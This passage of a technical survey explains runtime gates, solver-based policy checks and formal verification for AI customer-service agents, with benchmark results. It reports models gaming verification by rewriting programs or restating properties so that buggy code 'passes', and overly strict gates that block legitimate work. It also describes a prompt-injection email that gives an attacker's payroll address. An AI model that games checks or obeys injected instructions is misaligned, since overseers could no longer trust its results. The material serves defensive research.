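This describes configurations where every request uses mutual TLS but neither the token nor the address requirement holds for all of them. The company can then decide specifically whether some other second layer would be acceptable.

The model's conclusion that mutual TLS is necessary here looks doubtful, because a signed token and an approved address would also provide two layers. Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is safe if the model accepts only true steps. If it accepts a false step, that guarantee no longer holds, though the result may still be safe.

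The researchers tested the method on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the formulas the model proposed were equivalent. An expert judged the other 20, using test configurations that the researchers deployed. "Unsafe" means that the selected formula allows something the rule forbids.

| Selection method | Matches the expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
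| Most common formula | 8 | 7 | 5 (25%) |
| A model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 (10%) |
| Acar and Goldweber | 18 | 2 | 0 |

In one case, the rule required logging for all methods of a web interface. The most common translation also accepted an interface with no methods, since "all of its methods have logging" is true when there are none. Amazon treats that configuration as a violation. Acar and Goldweber's system chose the stricter formula, which also requires at least one method.

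Ordering the formulas made a large difference. When the same model judged each formula on its own, its selection was unsafe in five of the 20 cases, and it rejected every formula in another six.

No failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Among 152 further statements, at least three of the system's selections were unsafe. The real number may be higher, because the researchers inspected only selections flagged by the same model that had made the original judgements. The method also protects against only one kind of error, so a gate that refuses every cancellation would count as safe, although it would be useless to customers.

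### Finding ambiguity through disagreement

VERIMED looks for ambiguous sentences by translating each one into a formula several times. Hall and Eiers had a model write five independent formulas for each of the 64 dialysis requirements. For each pair of formulas A and B, a solver searched for a situation that satisfies A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A. If such a situation exists, the two formulas have different meanings, and the situation shows where they differ.

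Twelve requirements (19%) produced more than one meaning. Several disagreements were about boundaries. For example, one requirement covered flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. After the model used these examples to rewrite the sentences, all the new translations agreed. The same test on the airline's two readings of the time limit would return a booking exactly 24 hours old, which the fares department could discuss more easily than two formulas.

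Agreement does not prove that a translation is right, because the model may mistranslate a sentence the same way five times. The rewritten sentence can also have a meaning the author did not intend, so VERIMED shows it to a person for review.

Checking that the rules are consistent with each other cannot replace this review. Hall and Eiers deliberately introduced one error into each of the 64 requirements, including one that reversed the response to dangerously cold dialysis fluid. None of the errors produced a contradiction. The solver could distinguish 63 of the faulty requirements from the originals, but a company translating its policy for the first time has no correct formula to compare with.

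Concrete examples also help models correct their answers. In another experiment, a model answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and the solver checked each answer against the rules. With up to five attempts at correction, accuracy depended on the feedback:

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
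| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

A counterexample is a state of the machine that obeys the rules but conflicts with the model's answer. These scores measure agreement with the translated rules, so if the translation is wrong, the feedback trains the model to give wrong answers.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Since the fares department sets the cancellation rules, it should approve their formal version, while engineers maintain the code. Both need to be able to review a rule, and NOMOS makes this easier by storing the original policy sentence with each one. The airline could add a version number, the approver's name, and the dates when the rule applies.

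When a case exposes an ambiguity, the owner should clarify the policy itself. Cao describes how the maintainers of the airline benchmark corrected individual tasks instead. The benchmark's policy is unclear about whether a customer can upgrade a basic-economy ticket to get around the ban on changing its flights. After the corrections, one task allows this and another refuses it under the same policy.

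A policy can change while its eligibility formula stays the same. In *τ-bench*, the 2024 predecessor of the benchmark, the agent could cancel only trips that the customer had not begun. The 2025 policy keeps this restriction but adds that the agent must transfer customers to a human if they have already flown part of the trip. An engineer who compares only the formulas would miss this new instruction.

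Suppose the airline extends the limit from 24 to 48 hours during a week of storms. Before releasing the new version, engineers can use a solver to search for bookings that only the new rule allows, then for bookings that only the old rule allows. The first search should find only bookings between 24 and 48 hours old, and the second should find none. The fares department also has to decide whether the extension applies to tickets bought before the storms. If the airline keeps the old version and a record of when it applied, it can later explain why it refused a customer the week before the change.

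Automated checks should run again after every change. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks whenever it loads a rules file, so it also checks files edited by hand. Zhou and colleagues hope that regenerating the tools whenever the ontology changes will replace manual work, but they have not yet tested this.

The new policy also has to go into the model's prompt. If the airline updates only the program that checks cancellations, the prompt still contains the 24-hour limit, and the model may turn away a customer who booked 30 hours ago. If it does, it never proposes the cancellation, so the check doesn't run and no error appears in the log. If the airline updates only the prompt, the model will offer cancellations that the check then rejects. So the airline should release both updates from the same approved version of the policy.

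The form of the rules in the prompt matters less than whether they are complete and current. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), a system for answering financial questions, uses rules translated with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks only as guidance in the prompt. The program loads rules from the start of a file up to a fixed maximum, so a new rule at the end of a long file might never reach the model.

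Whenever NOMOS blocks a call, it returns the relevant policy sentence, which partly protects against an outdated prompt. For customers already in a conversation, the airline's program can insert the new policy the next time it assembles the model's input.

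## Checking each action and answer against the domain rules

The airline's eligibility formula prevents a wrong refund only if a program evaluates it before each cancellation. With the `eligible` function already written, a gate that does this needs only a few more lines:

```
def gate(tool, args, db, now):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return "allow", None
    b = db.get_reservation(args["reservation_id"])
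    if eligible(b, now):
        return "allow", None
    return "reject", failed_conditions(b, now)
```

In the airline case, `eligible` returns false for the 72-hour-old booking, so the gate rejects the call. The model receives the failed conditions and can use them to explain the refusal to the customer.

As with the Cedar rule, the booking time must come from the airline's own records. If the model supplied it as an argument, it could enter 14:00 on 15 May just because the customer said the booking was an hour old. The gate would then allow the cancellation, and the log would record that the call had passed the check.

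The same mistake is easy to make with identities. To check ownership, Hong and colleagues added a user ID to the arguments of a cancellation tool and compared it with the ticket owner's ID. But the model supplies the user ID, so if a customer types a stranger's booking number, the model could copy the stranger's ID from the booking record and pass the check. A live system should take the ID from the signed-in session instead.

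### Four gates on the airline benchmark

Reddy and colleagues measured how much gates help on the airline benchmark. They ran GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, on 50 customer-service tasks, five times each, with and without four gates. The first gate checked cancellations, and the second checked baggage changes against the customer's allowance. The third blocked changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocked changes to any record the agent had not yet read.

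| Agent | Trials per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 |

The replication used different random seeds and three times as many trials, so the gain for GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be luck. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because nobody has replicated it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

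Gates can raise task success because they prevent silent wrong states, in which the agent changes the database incorrectly without triggering a tool error. These accounted for 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures. When a gate rejects a call, the database stays unchanged and the model can still find a permitted way to finish. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five trials from 8% to 26%.

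Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate rejected something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In the task with the false timestamp, which resembles the airline case, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 trials, and agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

When Reddy and colleagues compared the rejected calls with the reference solutions, they included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that they had left out of the main experiment.

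| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. It made the most rejections, all correct, and it was the only gate whose removal from the set of five lowered the success rate. But the rate fell by only 2 points, which is fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. The passenger gate's rejections were also all correct, but they did not raise the score. An airline might still want that gate, because each rejection prevented a change the policy forbids.

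On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforced the rules, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions rejected no calls in 200 tasks.

The gates should also help less at an airline whose customers rarely ask for something forbidden. On eight airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues selected because they involve such requests, the gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12. The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks each time and found no second benchmark suitable for showing the effect.

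### What the model does after a rejection

A gate can stop a forbidden call, but the model must still choose a better action. In one task, a gate repeatedly rejected GPT-4o mini's calls, and the model failed all five trials. GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without them on three tasks in which gates rejected calls.

The wording of the rejection makes a large difference. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested four small open models on operations such as deleting files and granting access. In each test, the record had changed so that the action was no longer safe, and a check blocked it. The share of rejections after which the model tried the same action again depended on what it received:

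| Information in the rejection | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The record has a new version, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record has a new version, with its current contents | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current contents | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The airline's gate should therefore return "booked 72 hours ago, limit 24 hours" and not just "rejected".

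Part of the benefit may come from giving the model a second chance. *Think Before You Act* tests this on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1. Checks written in code raised success from 50% to 68% in a single trial per task. A placebo that sent back every database change once, without checking it, left success at 50%, so the content of the checks mattered for this model. But for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sending back every change once helped as much as the full system.

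That system allows two revisions of a rejected call and then executes the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but a model can still cancel an ineligible booking by repeatedly proposing the cancellation. The airline could instead transfer the customer to a human after the second rejection.

### Enforcing many rules at once

In their third study, Hong and colleagues added checks for nearly all the requirements they had judged code could enforce, across the airline, in-car and medical benchmarks. In the unprotected runs, the same checks recorded violations but did not block them. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checks had no effect on task success.

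| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

Neither airline gain is statistically significant, although a test with only 50 tasks could have missed a moderate effect. The medical gain is significant when both versions of the agent have the same eight tools. It is not significant (p = 0.27) when compared with the agent using the benchmark's original, more general tools, which succeeded in 64% of tasks. The study gives good reason to think that the checks did little harm to task success, but weaker evidence that they improve it in general.

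With the checks on, no run contained a violation. This follows from the study's design, because the same code defines and blocks violations. If the researchers had mistakenly written the cancellation limit as 48 hours instead of 24, the agent could have cancelled a 30-hour-old booking and the count would still have been zero. CAR-bench's own policy score rose from 0.83 to 0.97, which is more independent evidence because the score relies partly on an LLM judge.

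A call that breaks no rule can still be incorrect. Of 101 incorrect calls examined in *Think Before You Act*, 42 failed none of the questions the system had derived from the policy, because those questions covered the policy and not the customer's request. If a customer has two eligible bookings and the model cancels the wrong one, the gate allows it.

### Whether better models make gates unnecessary

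Without any gate, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of airline runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, though Hong and colleagues could not classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. If newer models keep reducing violations, a gate might seem to be a temporary fix.

Newer models need less correction. Reddy and colleagues' gates rejected calls in 43 of 250 trials with GPT-5.2. In *Think Before You Act*, the checks sent back an average of 0.08 proposals per airline run with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 with Qwen3.8-27B. With the checks, four of six models solved more tasks in all three runs, and two solved fewer.

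But a low rate can still mean many errors. At 0.03 per conversation, the gate would send back 300 proposals a day at an airline with 10,000 daily conversations. If only a third of these broke the policy, the gate would prevent 100 forbidden changes a day. Customers who find a story that works may use it again, so the benchmark rate may not hold for long.

A gate's mistakes matter more as models improve, because its precision falls as forbidden proposals become rarer. A gate that stops every forbidden cancellation but also blocks 2% of legitimate ones has a precision of 93% if 200 of 1,000 proposals are forbidden, but only 34% if a better model reduces that number to 10. The airline has good reason to keep a precise gate, such as one that compares two timestamps, which takes almost no compute. It should be more willing to drop a gate that often blocks legitimate requests.

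### Rules that are too broad

A rule that is correct for the case its author had in mind can be wrong for others. "Reject cancellations after 24 hours" gives the right result in the airline case, but it also blocks requests from customers whose flights the airline has cancelled. Tests therefore have to include legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden one.

Some rules deliberately block more than they need to. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a gate for agents that respond to attacks on a company's computers. It blocks disruptive actions against the most critical machines, such as the servers that manage logins, and treats any machine missing from the company's inventory as critical. This protects important servers that nobody has registered, but it also prevents the agent from isolating an infected laptop that is new to the network. In a test on 50 synthetic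 incidents, Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid actions.

The airline can find overly broad rules before they affect customers by running a new gate in recording mode, as Hong and colleagues did in their unprotected runs. The gate logs what it would have rejected, and staff review a sample. *Think Before You Act* describes a similar way of screening a check for whether the agent is giving up too early. In offline tests on the airline tasks, the check flagged 26% of transfers to a human in conversations that had otherwise gone well, so the researchers turned it off for those tasks.

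### Records that are out of date

Unlike a booking's creation time, some facts that a gate depends on can change, such as whether the flight has left. Agent-Lock copies the company's inventory once an hour and then keeps each entry in a cache for up to 60 minutes. A server that became critical at noon could therefore still be labelled unimportant almost two hours later. Addington proves that Agent-Lock never disrupts a critical machine, but the proof assumes that the labels are correct. Addington lists tests with outdated records as future work.

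Reading the live database removes most of this delay, but a short gap remains between the check and the change. For example, the gate at the start of this section could allow a cancellation because the customer has not flown, and the plane could leave before the cancellation tool runs.

Zheng and colleagues measured this problem in a PostgreSQL database. When they forced another program to change the record at the worst moment, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe change, whether the system checked before writing or didn't check at all. In a simulation with more natural timing, the figure for checking first was at most 0.2%. The gap therefore rarely causes harm by chance, but a busy system will sometimes hit it.

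They compared two remedies. A version guard rejects the change if the record's version number differs from the one the agent read. A predicate guard rechecks the conditions in the same database command that makes the change. Both prevented every unsafe change that their conditions covered. But when the intervening change was harmless, such as an update to an audit field, the version guard still blocked 80% of actions, while the predicate guard blocked none.

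For the airline, a predicate guard could look like this:

```
UPDATE reservations
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = :reservation_id
  AND NOT flown
  AND (created_at >= now() - interval '24 hours'
       OR airline_cancelled
       OR cabin = 'business'
       OR (insured AND reason_covered));
```

If `flown` becomes true after the gate's check but before this command, the command changes nothing and the tool can return an error.

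This works only if all the facts are in the same record. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions did not cover, and the predicate guard let through all five. In one, another job began to use a file just before the agent deleted it, and the list of such uses was in a separate table. Adding that table to the command helped when the new use was already saved, but not when the job was still saving it. The deletion was safe in every trial only when both the job and the agent had to lock the file's record first. The airline would need similar coordination if its departure system keeps flight status in a separate table.

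How well a version guard works also depends on where the version number comes from. When the guard used the number the model wrote in its call, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had been shown. No decisions led to an unsafe change when the guard used a number the program had recorded.

### Checking an answer instead of an action

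Suppose the customer only asks, "I booked an hour ago and haven't flown. Can I get a refund?" The model says yes without proposing a cancellation, so the gate has nothing to check, but the customer now expects a refund. To check the answer, a program first has to translate the sentence into values the rules can use.

Automated Reasoning checks, part of AWS's Bedrock Guardrails service, test text against a policy in two steps. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several LLMs first independently translate the text into premises and claims about the policy's variables. An SMT solver then tests the claims against the policy's rules. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations have the same meaning, and the developer sets the minimum share required.

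For the airline, a first rule might be:

```
(=> (and (not flown) (<= hoursSinceBooking 24)) eligible)
```

The arrow means "if ... then". This rule alone cannot catch a wrong "yes" for a three-day-old booking, because it does not exclude other ways to qualify. The policy also needs a rule for when a customer is not eligible:

```
(=> (and (> hoursSinceBooking 24) (not airlineCancelled)
         (not businessClass) (not coveredByInsurance))
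    (not eligible))
```

With both rules, the main verdicts would be:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example, where the answer is "Yes, you can cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the claim | Booked an hour ago, not flown |
| INVALID | The rules contradict the claim | Booked 72 hours ago, economy, uninsured, flight not cancelled |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim depends on facts not given | Booked 72 hours ago, nothing else known |
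| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | Booked an hour ago and also three days ago |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagree about the meaning | "I booked yesterday" |

Two further results report that the text is too complex to check or that some of it does not match any variable.

In the airline case, the verdict is VALID because the customer's "an hour ago" is taken as a premise, and a one-hour-old, unflown booking is eligible under the rules. To catch the lie, the airline's program has to send the facts from the booking record instead of the customer's version, which changes the verdict to INVALID.

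AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example. The sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if the policy has no variable for fake notes. Adding the variable would help only if the student admits the note is fake.

A VALID verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. If the model writes, "Yes, you can cancel, and we'll give you a €100 voucher," the solver may prove that the customer can cancel without checking the voucher promise. AWS recommends treating untranslated text as a warning sign. The checks do not protect against prompt injection, since they validate whatever text they receive. They also need the complete response, so the airline cannot display the answer word by word as the model generates it. They support only US English.

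Automated Reasoning checks report their findings but do not block anything. The airline's own program has to withhold an INVALID answer or send it back to the model, with the rules it contradicts, for another attempt. Otherwise, customers still receive the wrong answer.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses in both *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement describes the test behind the figure, and "up to" suggests a best case. The figure could mean that the checks approve 99% of correct answers, but a program that approved everything would score 100% on that measure. It could also mean that 99% of approved answers are correct, in which case the checks might still reject many correct ones. Neither reading gives the share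 of wrong answers that the checks catch, which the airline most needs to know.

AWS also says the checks offer mathematical guarantees, but these apply only to the solver's step. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that the translation may contain errors because LLMs do it, so the 99% figure cannot have been proved for the whole process.

### Evidence from text and evidence from tools

RvLLM checks text against rules written by experts, while SecureGARD checks proposed actions. Both research systems show that the result of a check depends heavily on what the program accepts as a fact.

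Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, encoded 31 of the 53 regulations in Singapore's rapid transit rules, which took a researcher three days. One says that anyone on railway premises must not chew gum:

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

An LLM reads a description of a scene and decides whether each statement is true, false or unknown for each person. If Alex is chewing gum on a crowded train, both InRailway(Alex) and ChewGum(Alex) are true. Ordinary code applies the rule, derives that Alex is not chewing gum, and reports the contradiction.

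Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 304 scenes, 280 of which contained a violation. Adding RvLLM raised the share of violations detected by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. However, they counted a violation as detected if either the model or RvLLM found it, so the share could not have fallen. For the same reason, false alarms could not have fallen, and they rose for six of the 13 models. Only 24 scenes were harmless, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

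How many errors a rule check catches also depends on the model that interprets the text. With the same rules, in a test on mathematical inequalities, RvLLM caught 52.2% of one model's wrong solutions when DeepSeek-V3 interpreted them and 21.7% when a smaller Qwen model did.

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology that records which facts each kind of action requires and which tools can establish them. A fact counts as verified only if it comes from the structured result of a successful tool call. The system then classifies each proposed action as ready, waiting or forbidden. "Waiting" means a required fact is missing but the agent may still be able to obtain it.

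In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. A malicious email gives an attacker's address for Dora and says someone has already verified it. Sending the file requires a verified recipient, and the email doesn't count as verification, so the agent cannot send it yet. When the agent looks up Dora in the contacts and finds a different address, SecureGARD forbids the original action. The airline case would work the same way if cancelling required a verified booking time, since the customer's message could not supply one.

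RvLLM would accept the customer's date, because it takes its facts from the text. In the transit test, it skipped any rule whose conditions it could not fully evaluate, so a missing fact could hide a violation. SecureGARD instead blocks the action until the agent finds the missing fact.

Xiong and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on three prompt-injection benchmarks, but the ontology's rules were only partly responsible. In 421 of 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, another component altered suspicious tool results before the model received them. In 38 runs, the model proposed an action that served the attack, and the rules rejected or postponed such an action in 13 runs. When the researchers turned off the reasoning about verified facts, the attack success rate rose only to 0.21%, or about one run in 477. The rules made more difference on ASB, where adding 24 of them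 reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to zero.

SecureGARD's strictness also prevents some legitimate work. On AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o mini completed 58.8% of tasks with SecureGARD and 67.4% without it. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and changing conditions, adding SecureGARD reduced Qwen3.8-Flash's completion rate from 73.3% to 26.7%.

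## Proving that code meets its specification

The gate that rejects the airline customer's cancellation and the function that would have paid the refund are both programs, so either can contain bugs. Ordinary tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In formal verification, engineers instead prove mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input the proof covers.

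A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. The proof shows that if the function starts with the precondition true, it finishes with the postcondition true. The proof guarantees nothing if the precondition is false at the start.

### A three-line refund

The refund function below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

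```
method Refund(b: Booking) returns (amount: int)
  requires 0 <= b.refunded <= b.paid
  modifies b
  ensures b.status == Cancelled
  ensures b.paid == old(b.paid)
  ensures b.refunded == b.paid
  ensures amount == b.paid - old(b.refunded)
  ensures amount >= 0
{
  amount := b.paid - b.refunded;
  b.refunded := b.refunded + amount;
  b.status := Cancelled;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. `old(...)` means the value before the function ran, and `modifies b` forbids changes to any other booking. The record contains the price the customer paid and any money the airline has already refunded, such as for a bag the customer decided not to bring.

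To prove the function correct, let p be the price and r the money already returned, with 0 ≤ r ≤ p.

1. After the first line, amount = p − r. This cannot be negative, because r ≤ p.
2. After the second line, refunded = r + (p − r) = p.
3. The last line changes only the status.

At the end, the booking is cancelled, the price is still p, the total refunded is p, and the amount to send is p − r. The argument uses no particular values of p and r, so it covers every price and earlier refund. Dafny's verifier carries out this reasoning automatically by turning the conditions into formulas for an SMT solver. For longer functions, especially those with loops, the programmer often needs to supply intermediate steps.

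A small omission in a specification can let faulty code pass verification. Without the line `b.paid == old(b.paid)`, a function could lower the recorded price to the amount already returned, send the customer nothing, and still satisfy every other line.

In the airline case, suppose the ticket cost €240 and the airline has not refunded any of it. The booking is 72 hours old, so the customer is not entitled to a refund. `Refund` still returns 240, records a refund of €240 and cancels the booking, exactly as specified, because neither the code nor the specification takes the booking's age into account.

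Engineers could add the precondition `eligible(b, now)`. The proof would still succeed, but it would no longer cover the three-day-old booking. Dafny would require any Dafny code that calls `Refund` to prove first that the booking is eligible. A model's tool call comes from outside that code, so a program would still have to test eligibility at run time. If the engineers instead put the rule in the postcondition, so that only eligible bookings may end up cancelled, the verifier would reject these three lines until someone added the test.

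Some teams do prove the business rule itself. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from category.xyz, describes how blockchain developers proved that any transaction their network accepts can pay at least its processing fees when it runs. The proof covers a model of the system and took four person-weeks in July 2025. The developers would not be surprised if AI agents now reduced that to less than one.

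### Monitoring a single execution

Engineers finish a proof before deployment, so it covers every permitted booking but uses no facts about a particular customer's booking. A gate checks the actual booking at run time, but its result applies to only one proposed action.

Runtime verification falls between the two. A program called a monitor follows one execution, such as one conversation with all its tool calls, and tests it against a formal property. Like a proof, it can deal with properties that span many steps, but it covers only that execution.

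*interwhen* describes a monitor for LLM reasoning and tool calls. After each step, every rule has one of three values: true, false, or unknown if the steps so far do not settle the matter. Suppose the airline has a rule that no cancellation may depend on an upgrade bought in the same conversation. The customer with the three-day-old economy booking tries to qualify by upgrading first, which a gate that checks each request separately would miss:

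| Latest step | Value of the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up the booking | Unknown |
| The agent upgrades it to business class | Unknown |
| The agent proposes to cancel it | False |

To save time, interwhen runs most checks while the model generates text. If a check finds a violation, the system discards the text after that point, and the model resumes from there with an explanation of the error. Calls that change data must wait for the check. After five failed corrections, the system returns "No solution". On the telecom tasks from the same benchmark as the airline tasks, interwhen raised the average success rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, from 32% to 87%.

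A monitor can also check for actions that bypassed the gate. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes comparing a log of approved actions with the changes that took place. The changes and approved actions must match one to one. If the airline's database showed a cancelled booking with no approved cancellation, the system would stop the session.

Metere's scheme covers "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It has a trust level for skills with a machine-checked proof of what they can do, but Metere calls that level aspirational. A skill at that level would still get the same run-time checks as one that had only passed tests.

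### What a proof leaves to trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to be meaningful, but that the proof does not establish. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean very different things. Listing the trusted base makes the phrase more precise.

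**The specification** comes first, as the refund function shows. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to specifications, models and assumptions. A theorem that looks false can pass automated checks if its definitions are misleading. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven small Lean files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three deceptive files passed every automated check, including one by a separate checker, and only a person who read the definitions could notice the trick.

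**The proof checker** is the program that accepts or rejects a proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of LLMs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is also small, so it is less likely to contain errors, but a reader commenting on LWN (2026) points out that checkers can still have bugs that make them accept invalid proofs.

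**The compiler** translates source code into instructions for the processor. Even if engineers prove the source code correct, a compiler bug may make the resulting program wrong. One remedy is a verified compiler, such as CompCert for C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification.

In 2011, computer scientists at the University of Utah tested CompCert with randomly generated C programs and found that it translated some of them incorrectly. They traced errors to front-end code that CompCert's proof did not cover at the time. They found none in the optimization steps that the proof covered, although the other compilers they tested had many bugs in those steps.

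Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that engineers can avoid trusting the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program. Instead, they need a correct formal model of the processor's instructions.

**The hardware** has to behave like that model. Another reader in the same LWN discussion recalls that Intel formally verified its arithmetic circuits after the FDIV bug, which made some Pentium chips divide certain numbers incorrectly.

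A proof covers only situations that fit its bounds and assumptions. These may include a maximum input size, a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), or an operating system that behaves as documented.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For a long time, the labor of writing proofs limited formal verification to a few critical programs. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

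In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem. For one test program P, the theorem is:

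for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally on x.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each theorem covers a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. Claude proved 239 such theorems in a few weeks, and the core of Rocq, a widely used proof assistant, checked them.

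The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

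The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does in response to each request, while these theorems mostly concern crashes. A compression library proved never to crash could still corrupt every file. Claude did prove a stronger property for one piece of code, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which is that it follows the published standard for its data format. The project is still a large advance, since most software has no proof of any kind.

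A proof about a program compiled for RISC-V does not automatically apply to the same source code compiled for x86, and most servers use x86 or Arm processors. Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model, but reports what is probably the first published proof to cover a Linux program's entire run on x86.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, compiled for Arm processors. These include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. People can review those 26,000 lines, though it would take a long time. The verified program covers one-to-one messaging but not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes'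 *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

When the same model writes the specification and the proof, it may prove something easier than the developer wanted. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) measured this on 206 short Python programs, half correct and half buggy, each with a property it was supposed to satisfy. GPT-5.6 Sol had to translate the programs into Dafny and find proofs that the verifier accepted.

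Without restrictions, the model produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. It had rewritten the program in 57% of the unsound proofs, restated the property using functions it had invented in another 35%, and openly assumed something without proof in the remaining 8%.

Lahiri's pipeline prevents much of this by splitting the work into stages. The model first defines the Python library functions and infers the precondition from the documentation, before it has access to the property. It then translates the program and labels each translated line with the original line. After that, it can add proof steps, but ordinary code checks that the program, precondition and property stay the same.

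To show that a program is wrong, the pipeline has to prove that the property fails on some input. A failed attempt to prove the property is not enough, because the model may have missed a proof that exists. For example, a function should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average, but a buggy version adds 1 only to the total before dividing. On the list [0, 0], the result should be 1, but the buggy version returns ½.

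The pipeline refuted 46% of the buggy programs, and 89% of its refutations were right. The table shows which programs each method accepted as correct.

| Method | Correct programs accepted | Buggy programs accepted | Precision of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, in stages | 70% | 5% | 94% |
| Dafny, without stages | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| A model's judgement, no proof | 46% | 2% | 96% |

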